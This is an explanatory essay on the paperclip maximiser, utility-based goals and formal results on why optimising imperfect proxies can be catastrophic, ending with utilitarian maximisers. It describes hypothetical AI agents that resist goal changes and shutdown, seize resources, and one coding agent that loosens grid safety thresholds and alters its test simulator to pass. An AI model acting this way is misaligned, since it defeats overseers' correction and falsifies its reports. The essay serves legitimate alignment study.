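# Paperclip maximisers, utilitarian maximisers and the alternatives to utility-based goals

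## What is the paperclip maximiser, and what is a utility-based goal?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine is far more capable than any human, and it eventually turns the Earth, with everyone on it, into paperclips or the means of making them. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the story since 2003 to argue that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and that a goal can be deadly even if the machine pursuing it has no malice. The story also illustrates a way of describing goals from economics and decision theory, in which a goal is a quantity and a rational agent acts to make that quantity as large as it can.

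### Two versions of the story

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first is part of a list of ways in which a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from earlier technologies. One difference is that its motives need not resemble ours. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it might care only about manufacturing paperclips and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". In the second passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and their machine transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

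An agent of this sort resists changes to its goal because it judges every option by the goal it has now. If it let someone rewrite that goal, it would later work for something else and fewer paperclips would exist, which is a bad outcome by its present standard. Bostrom offers this argument as a reassurance. A true friend would not choose to become a person who wants to hurt you, and a superintelligence that starts out friendly can likewise be relied on not to discard its friendliness deliberately. But by the same reasoning, an agent with a foolish goal would protect that goal too. Bostrom exempts humans, whose drives compete and shift, and who may have no top goal.

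Bostrom recommended giving the machine philanthropic values through an explicit top goal, because the stability argument depends on having one that is clearly identified. This keeps the architecture of the paperclip maximiser and changes only the goal. He saw that the goal could still be wrong in less obvious ways than maximising paperclips. The machine might bring about a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people would now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing had been irreversibly lost.

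Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also wrote about paperclips in the early 2000s, had a different accident in mind. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki article edited by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, reports his later explanation that nobody in his version asks for paperclips. The designers aim at some other goal, but the system's internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The pattern that satisfies this goal with the fewest resources happens to be a tiny molecular one shaped something like a paperclip. The newer name uses "squiggle" to stop readers from picturing a factory that makes ordinary paperclips.

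This can happen because developers do not write a goal into the system they train. They adjust the system until its behaviour scores well, and several different internal goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares now doubt that training would produce just one goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence with anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange concerns. For every one of them, it could find a better use of the world than keeping people happy, alive and free.

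A forum post called *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* shows the difference with two characters, John and his superintelligent AI, Mary. John asks Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She takes him literally, empties his bank account, opens factories and eventually turns the stars into paperclips. John might have saved himself by asking for ten. Now suppose a quirk of Mary's design and training data has made her fond of making paperclips. She makes mountains of them whether John asks for ten or for a holiday in Bali, and rewording the request won't help him because his request isn't why she makes them.

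Researchers call John's badly worded request a case of outer misalignment, and Mary's indifference to his request a case of inner misalignment. Bostrom's programmers needed a better goal for the machine, or a way for it to work out what they had meant. Yudkowsky's designers needed control over which goal the machine learns, and a way to check which one it has learnt. Both tasks are necessary, because perfect control over learning would still give the machine a badly chosen goal if that was the one selected, and a perfectly chosen goal is useless if training instils another. In both cases, "proxy" means the goal that the agent actually has, as distinct from what its designers want.

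### Utility, expected utility and maximisers

Both versions assume that the machine's goal works like a score. Decision theorists call such a score a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows exactly what its actions will lead to, it also needs a way to compare uncertain prospects. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, with P(o) for the probability that action A leads to outcome o, and U(o) for the utility of that outcome:

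EU(A) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands, then dry but carrying the umbrella, then wet. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit this ranking, here assigned to two different walkers.

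| | If it rains (0.6) | If it stays dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker 1 takes the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Walker 1 leaves it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Walker 2 takes the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Walker 2 leaves it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Walker 1 should take the umbrella and Walker 2 should leave it at home. They rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes differ. Walker 1 rates the encumbered walk exactly halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so would need at least an even chance of dry weather to risk going without the umbrella. Walker 2 rates it only a third of the way up, so a one-in-three chance is enough. The actual chance is 0.4, which lies between the two thresholds. The starting point and unit of the scale do not matter, so adding seven to all of a walker's numbers, or doubling them, would not change the advice.

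A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky specifies a utility function linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Because the function is linear, the billionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first, and no number of them is enough. Linearity also means that the agent judges gambles by their average yield. Offered a certain million paperclips or a one-in-ten chance of twenty million, all lasting equally long, it gambles, since the gamble yields two million on average. As Yudkowsky notes, the agent need only prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to yield more paperclips, so it does not have to be omniscient.

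### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes

The main reason to think that describing an agent by a utility function isn't arbitrary is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem starts from preferences between gambles, with no numbers attached, and places four conditions on them, which Abram Demski lists in the wiki entry *VNM Theorem*.

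Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. Continuity requires that, if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. The walkers' thresholds of one half and one third were the probabilities in such mixtures. Independence requires that an agent who prefers B to A also prefers "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C", for any gamble C and any p above zero.

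If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds, and *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) presents a formal proof that the conditions are necessary and sufficient. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses the proof checker Lean 4 to verify that such a function exists and is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

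The mathematics is sound, but the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent prefers. An agent that loves paperclips and one that loves humanity can both satisfy the axioms. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything, because its choices can fit a table of utilities that exists nowhere in the machine. And it applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, which capable agents may not have to do. Many philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, deny that rationality requires the completeness axiom.

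### Why intelligence does not correct the goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is Bostrom's reply to many people's first reaction to the paperclip story, that nothing so clever would want something so stupid. It depends on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. One may call this man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. On the same grounds, Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if objective moral facts moved every fully rational being, because a system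 might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open how likely any particular goal is and how hard it would be to give a system a chosen goal.

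The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would nonetheless seek many of the same means. If it is right, a superintelligence's behaviour would be partly predictable even though its final goal could be almost anything. Bostrom names five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, compares three machines whose goals are to calculate digits of pi, to fill the universe with diamond, and to keep a reward button pressed. Factories would help all three, whether to build computers, to synthesise diamonds, or to make walls and weapons for guarding the button, and all three would do better by surviving. Human beings get in the way because they might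 switch the machine off and because they are made of what Yudkowsky calls "atoms it can use for something else".

Modest goals can also be unsafe. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but if using more resources has no downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility, it never has a reason to stop.

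Bostrom himself points out several limits to the convergence thesis. An agent that cannot expand easily may find it wasteful to accumulate more resources, and rivals of similar power complicate the calculation in ways he says are not fully understood. An agent might even change its own final goals, for instance so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments for catastrophe. Even if power would be useful for a wide range of goals, that alone does not establish that an agent will seek it on a scale that endangers humanity. The paperclip story avoids this gap by assuming that its agent has a goal without limit, faces no equal, and always takes the best available action.

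### Putting happiness in place of paperclips

The word "utility" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it to mean pleasure or happiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most decision theorists today use it to mean a measure of preference, so the paperclip maximiser has a utility function even if nothing in its universe is happy.

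The two meanings coincide in proposals for a machine that maximises happiness. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. A given amount of welfare adds the same to that sum whether it belongs to people who already exist or to new beings created to enjoy it.

A machine built on this view would have a far kinder goal than making paperclips, and one that many thoughtful people have defended as the whole of morality. But it would still be a maximiser, with the same reasons to gather resources and resist correction. The sum it maximises might be largest in a universe filled with hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Other worthy goals have the same difficulty. Multicore and colleagues point out that an optimiser told to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising every human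 at once.

Such cases may show that the designers chose the wrong quantity and need to find the right one, much as Bostrom proposed in 2003. Or the fault may lie in telling an agent to maximise, because any quantity simple enough to specify would do similar damage once a powerful enough agent tried to make it as large as possible.

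## Why does maximising a slightly wrong goal lead to an extreme outcome?

When resources are limited, anything an agent uses for a good that its goal omits is unavailable for the goods that its goal counts. A maximiser therefore puts nothing into the omitted good unless it has to. The result is a corner solution, an optimum that puts all resources into one use and none into the others. In the paperclip story, for example, all the available matter ends up in paperclips and none in people. The harm a corner solution does depends on the kind of mistake in the goal and on the shape of the values that the goal was supposed to capture.

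### Dividing 100 units between two goods

Suppose people care about two goods and have 100 units of a resource to divide between them, a units for the first and b for the second. If the true value of a division is √a + √b, each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and the best division is (50, 50), with a value of about 14.1.

The designers give the agent a proxy that counts only the first good. Starting from (50, 50), the agent can raise its score by moving one unit from the second good to the first. The same move raises its score at every later step, so it stops only at (100, 0), where the true value is 10.

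The table repeats the exercise for two other kinds of true value. The agent does exactly the same thing in every row.

| True value | At (50, 50) | At (99, 1) | At (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| √a + √b | 14.1 | 10.9 | 10 |
| ln a + ln b | 7.8 | 4.6 | no lower limit |

If the two goods are perfect substitutes, as in the first row, people lose nothing. With square roots they lose a moderate amount. With logarithms the loss has no limit. The value is about zero when a hundredth of a unit of the second good remains, and about −9.2 when a millionth remains. The logarithm suits a good that nobody can do without, such as breathable air.

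Maximising a proxy can also lead to the corner when the proxy includes every good. The proxy a + 0.99b counts both goods but underrates the second by one per cent. The agent gains 0.01 for each unit it moves from b to a, so it moves all of them. The proxy √a + 0.9√b underrates the second good by ten per cent, but an agent maximising it settles near (55, 45), where the true value is 14.12 instead of 14.14. A small error in the weights does great damage if the proxy is linear and the true values have diminishing returns, but very little if the proxy has the same diminishing returns as the true values.

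### Why omitted goods fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general model. It describes the state of the world by a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. A cost function that rises with every attribute rules out states that would take too many resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's proxy covers only J of the L attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step until its proxy score is as high as possible.

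Their first theorem states that, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof uses the swap from the example above. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy score. It could spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the score, so the agent could not have been at its optimum.

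That alone does not establish any harm, as the first row of the table shows. The second theorem gives the condition under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are feasible (ignoring the floors) and at least as good as u must be compact, meaning that it contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, the agent eventually brings true utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

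Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility people get from devoting slightly more resources to it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful, and the agent keeps making them because its proxy does not measure the loss.

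Their illustration is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. True utility is highest when each amount is 5, for a total of 20. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. At the proxy's optimum, those two are about 7.1 each and the others are zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a designer who checked the system early would have seen it working. The same eventual loss occurs whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

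### When the corner is worse than the starting point

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness explains the harm poorly. In one way the condition is too weak, because the guarantee applies only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The compactness condition holds. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the agent started from (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started from (2, 2), where the floor prevented it from sacrificing more beauty.

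In another way, the condition is too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If no state has utility below some level u, then the set of states at least as good as u includes every feasible state, and without the floors that set is unbounded. But a lower limit on utility does not protect against a bad proxy. Neth rescales the utilities in the example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states are ranked. The agent still goes to the same corner, although compactness now fails.

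Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every state where true utility is highest, so no state that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility. Actual Balance is more demanding. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor in the present state of the world, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, an agent that maximises the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications may gain at first by accepting slightly less significant papers, but once their significance is at a minimum, no number of papers will make up for the loss.

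Actual Balance almost states the conclusion, so it explains less than the compactness condition was meant to. But people can judge it directly. They don't need a view on how utility behaves at infinity to say whether a world without freedom, or without breathable air, would be worse than the present one, whatever else it contained.

Neth's remaining criticism is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy might instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, such as the plain sum x + y when the true value is a weighted sum. Or people might care about x but measure y because the two have usually been correlated, as health and daily step count are. The first theorem covers this last case, because if the proxy contains only y, then x is an omitted attribute and the agent drives it to its floor, however strong the correlation was before the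 agent began. The theorem does not apply to proxies with the wrong weights, since these omit nothing.

### Correcting the goal along the way

Both papers consider ways of stopping the agent before it reaches the corner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the problem disappears if the agent can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, because any gain in proxy score is then a gain in true utility. They also consider letting a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the agent may waste resources, these updates guarantee nothing, and the safest choice is to switch the agent off at once. Otherwise, the person can make steady progress by always putting the currently most sensitive attributes in the proxy, so long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the most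 and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others fixed.

Neth objects that designers use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this requires. A designer who could measure every attribute, and its sensitivity in every state, would have little reason to use one. Neth would rather let the agent maximise the best available proxy and stop it when things start to get worse. The person overseeing it then needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. This can still be hard to tell, because damage may be delayed and a decline may have other causes. The agent must also let people stop it, and an agent that judges every option by its present goal has a reason not to.

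### One wrong value among many right ones

The proxies discussed so far have been systematically wrong, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a goal that is right about almost every state of the world. In its scenario, researchers train an agent until its value function passes some test of how close it is to human values, then release the agent to optimise the world.

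Their definition of an optimiser covers many methods of optimisation at once. An optimiser takes a value function, a starting probability for each state of the world, and a number k that stands for optimising power, and it returns a new set of probabilities. It must satisfy four conditions:

1. With zero power, the probabilities stay as they were.
2. As power increases, the expected value of the target never falls.
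3. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose value is close to the highest available.
4. In the same limit, the expected value of the target approaches that highest value.

The third and fourth conditions are equivalent when values have an upper and a lower limit. One optimiser that meets all four multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × the agent's value for that state), then rescales the results to add up to one.

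Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would most like both trains to go straight on. If only one turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's values match the human ones in three of the four states, but it gives the crash the highest possible value. The table applies the formula above to these values, starting from equal probabilities.

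| State | Human value | Agent's value | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 28% | 26% | <1% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 23% | 4% | <1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 17% | <1% | <1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 31% | 70% | 99% |
| Expected human value | | | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

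A weak agent with these values does hardly worse than one that chooses at random. A strong agent crashes the trains almost every time, because it searches for the option with the highest value, and that is the one whose value is wrong.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting point, drives expected human value down to the lowest level in that world as the optimiser's power grows. Their Theorem 4.1 covers finite worlds where no state is perfect (has a human value of 1). In such a world, a catastrophic proxy can pass their test if and only if the test tolerates a disagreement in at least one state. To exclude catastrophic proxies in a world of two switches, the test must rule out an error rate of one in four. With twenty switches, it must rule out an error in any of more than a million configurations.

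Theorem 4.2 covers worlds in which people regard some states as perfect and assign at least three different values across all states. In these worlds, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about the worst state and every perfect one, because a perfect state that kept its value of 1 would still be among the agent's top choices. If 100 of a world's 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs at least 101 errors. A single error could still be dangerous, because if it gives the worst state the same top score as the perfect ones, some optimisers will choose the worst state. The definition doesn't count such a proxy as catastrophic, because it requires the proxy to fail under every optimiser.

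These results concern how often the proxy is wrong and put no limit on the size of its errors. In the railway example, one value is off by the full length of the scale. If the agent's value for every state were instead within 0.05 of the human value, the state it chose could be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the proxy could overrate the chosen state and underrate the best state by at most 0.05 each. A proxy with small errors everywhere is therefore safe to maximise, at least in this model. However, it is hard to know that a proxy has only small errors, because a test that samples states may miss a large error in a rare one.

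In the continuous version of the model, the world is a bounded space with infinitely many states, and values vary smoothly across it. The researchers guarantee that, for states sampled at random, the agent's values differ from the human ones by more than some tolerance only with a small probability. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can always meet this guarantee, however small the tolerance and the probability. They construct one by adding a spike to the human value function at the worst state, thin enough that random sampling almost never lands on it.

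### Goals that count everything but weigh it wrongly

Cross and colleagues also consider the proxies that Neth said were missing from the earlier model. A "tradeoff proxy" increases with every attribute that people care about, and may differ from human values only in how it trades one attribute against another. The relevant states are those on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Every point on the frontier is the maximum of some tradeoff proxy, so an agent with such a proxy can reduce human value to a given level if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad.

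In the example with 100 units, the frontier is every division that uses them all, and its worst points are the two corners. Maximising the proxy a + 0.99b leads to one of them. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that correctly cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it values meals too highly, its best plan may be to serve as many as possible with no regard for satisfaction. The guarantee is still useful, because an agent of this kind ends on the frontier and so does not destroy anything people value without getting more of something else they value. It reaches the worst possible state only when the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues call unnatural.

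Another slight weighting error occurs when a proxy rewards a means as well as the end it serves. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the end earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a small reward for the means, and an agent that stays there earns M/20 per step on average. If each trip to the end took 100 steps, the agent would earn only about M/100 per step by going. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the means permanently, like a saver who never spends money because they enjoy having it slightly too much.

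Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they do not show how often training would produce one, and they describe the spike in the continuous case as "not particularly natural". Estimating the probability would require an assumption about which value functions training tends to favour. Learned functions are usually fairly simple, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes. The theorems do refute the idea that a high score on a test of values is enough to make unlimited optimisation safe. Cross and colleagues take them as a reason to look at other designs, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the better actions instead of taking the best.

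### How much information would a safe goal need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address the typical case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They first distinguish two kinds of objective. An outcome-based objective, which they call consequentialist, scores the results of what an agent does, however the agent produced them. An action-based objective, which they call deontological, scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Approval of actions, a later proposal, is also action-based. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But this leaves the agent to choose the method, and the number of possible methods is vast.

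Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy score depends on how many power cuts occur and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Protective shutdowns cause most power cuts, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve the score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who noticed this trick could rule it out, but they argue that there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

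Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two reference values. Contemporary value is the best that an agent could be expected to achieve with no information about the environment or human preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, neither helping nor hurting anyone. Primordial value is the best that a highly capable agent could be expected to achieve while maximising a goal unrelated to human preferences. They expect primordial value to be far lower, since a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two values.

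Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the amount of information about human preferences that a proxy must contain if a fully informed maximiser is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The outcome used is the one for which this probability is highest. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the value of pursuing a random goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. (Formally, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one whose probability of heads is the threshold and one whose probability of heads is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.) The factor 1/p appears because identifying a single safe outcome is no use if the agent cannot attain it. The proxy must in effect list enough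 alternatives that at least one is likely to be possible.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the random-goal figure is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If any particular outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, equivalent to 2.3 billion yes-or-no answers about what people want. That is a lot to collect, but not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for their coding agent: specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. However, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the paper does not measure and which may be very different from the length of a complete description of one.

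The theorem applies, on average over the designer's uncertainty, to every proxy that contains too little information, so it is stronger than a proof that some bad proxy exists. This generality depends on assuming that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so nobody could learn from the badness of one blackout that another would also be bad. A second theorem relaxes this assumption slightly by dividing outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. The resulting limit has the same form. Human preferences have much more structure than that, and a learner could use it to need less information. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

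The paper's third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It considers an agent that maximises its proxy score minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. The default is to choose at random among the policies that look best before the agent knows anything about its environment or what people want. A parameter sets how much the score counts relative to the penalty, and so how hard the agent optimises. If some of these default policies are in fact better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount with which the agent does better than contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure. A poor goal can therefore be useful if the agent pursues it gently. Like the theorems about catastrophic proxies, this one is only an existence proof. It does not show designers how to find the right level,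 and the improvement might be tiny.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The same researchers later replaced these reference values. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains that they had earlier used the value that a maximally competent agent would achieve while pursuing an unrelated goal. Whether that value is low depends on what such an agent would do, which is far from obvious and is part of what the theory is supposed to establish.

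The new upper reference point, baseline value, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent at all. The lower one, orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build structures out of blocks, this might mean filling every cell of the world with a random type of block, or leaving every cell empty. Either way the city that a player had spent years building would be gone. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

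V ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

Knocking over a vase lowers performance below the baseline, but not nearly enough to count as a catastrophe. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In the paper's small grid world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree η = 0.5.

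This definition also differs from that of Cross and colleagues, who use the unqualified word "catastrophic" only for the worst state that exists. Marklund and colleagues argue that a malicious agent would aim for the worst state, whereas the usual worry about AI is indifference. They compare an indifferent AI to people who cut down a rainforest for their own purposes, which is disastrous for the animals but better for them than deliberate torture. In Minecraft, a player with a phobia of spiders would prefer an empty world to a city of giant spiders. The paperclip maximiser fits this account well, since it leaves nothing of what people valued but does so without malice. The new paper gives a definition and a way of interpreting it, but the theorems about information described above still use the older pair of reference values.

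### Assumptions behind the results

All of these models assume a true utility function that gives a definite value to every state of the world or every outcome. Neth's assumption is the weakest, since Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, and the ordering may have gaps. The models also treat the agent as pursuing a single score, which Neth acknowledges is controversial.

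The harmful results also require the score to stay fixed while the agent works. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person revise the score, harm is no longer guaranteed. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest continual learning about human preferences as a possible remedy, and note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system. A frozen system is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it would behave as though it were.

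Finally, the agent has to be extremely good at what it does. Neth, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Cross and colleagues prove what happens in the limit, as the agent approaches the highest possible score, but not how soon the harm begins. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that already knows its environment and picks the best policy for its proxy. The first three models also leave out rivals, accidents and other forces that might keep the agent from its optimum, although Neth thinks it would be unwise to rely on such forces to protect people.

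## Why would a maximising altruist also reach an outcome most people reject?

In these models the harm comes from a gap between the agent's proxy and what people value. But suppose total utilitarians build an agent with exactly the goal they believe in, which is to maximise the sum of welfare. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues that with enough power this agent would also kill everyone. "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, and Carlsmith argues that the two agents have the same structure because each wants to fill the universe with one favoured pattern. People who already exist are very unlikely to fit that pattern, so both agents would further their goals by using the matter in people's bodies for something else.

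### People as an inefficient use of matter

If welfare is pleasure, a maximising altruist would favour hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom describes how a machine with pleasure as its final goal might first make "computronium", matter organised for computation, and then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Simulating an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Haggstrom (2014) quotes, Bostrom concludes that "a likely consequence is that we all die".

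Suppose the machine has 1,000 units of resources. Each produces 1 unit of welfare if used to support human lives and 50 if turned into hedonium.

| Resources for people | Resources for hedonium | Total welfare | Shortfall from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 500 | 500 | 25,500 | 49% |
| 10 | 990 | 49,510 | 0.98% |
| 1 | 999 | 49,951 | 0.098% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 | none |

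Leaving people 1% of the resources would reduce the welfare the machine could produce by only about 1%. It still wouldn't do so, because 49,510 units is less than 50,000. This is another corner solution, and it does not depend on hedonium being fifty times better. If hedonium yielded 1.01 units instead of 50, the maximum would be 1,010, still with nobody left alive. The victims' distress would not necessarily change the outcome either. Replacing the people who live on the last 1% gains 490 units, so the machine would do it even if they suffered 400 units of fear and pain as they died.

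Bostrom is reluctant to accept this sacrifice and suggests a compromise in which people keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, and the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium. A footnote to *Being nicer than Clippy* cites an estimate of roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies, so the preserve would take up about one part in twenty billion. Most people would gladly accept that. A maximiser would still refuse, because the preserve gives up a whole galaxy's worth of pleasure, however small a fraction of the total that is. Anyone who finds the compromise obviously right must therefore care about something besides the total.

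The two outcomes are similar in what happens to existing people, but that does not make them equally bad. A universe of paperclips might contain no experience at all, whereas a universe of hedonium would contain more pleasure than humanity has ever known. The argument also relies on the factual assumptions that digital minds can feel pleasure and that they need fewer resources to do so than people do. If only human brains could feel pleasure, the machine would have a reason to keep us alive.

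### The experience machine and the utility monster

A maximising altruist might have no reason to let us live as we do now. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a tank in which people float with electrodes attached to their brains. The machine gives them any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and while inside they think it is really happening. Every two years they come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

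One reason to refuse is that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". The machine also confines them to a reality that people have constructed. In 1989 Nozick made the same point without a tank. Few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfaction if it depended on the child never discovering that friends only pretended to admire the child's work and that a seemingly faithful partner was having affairs.

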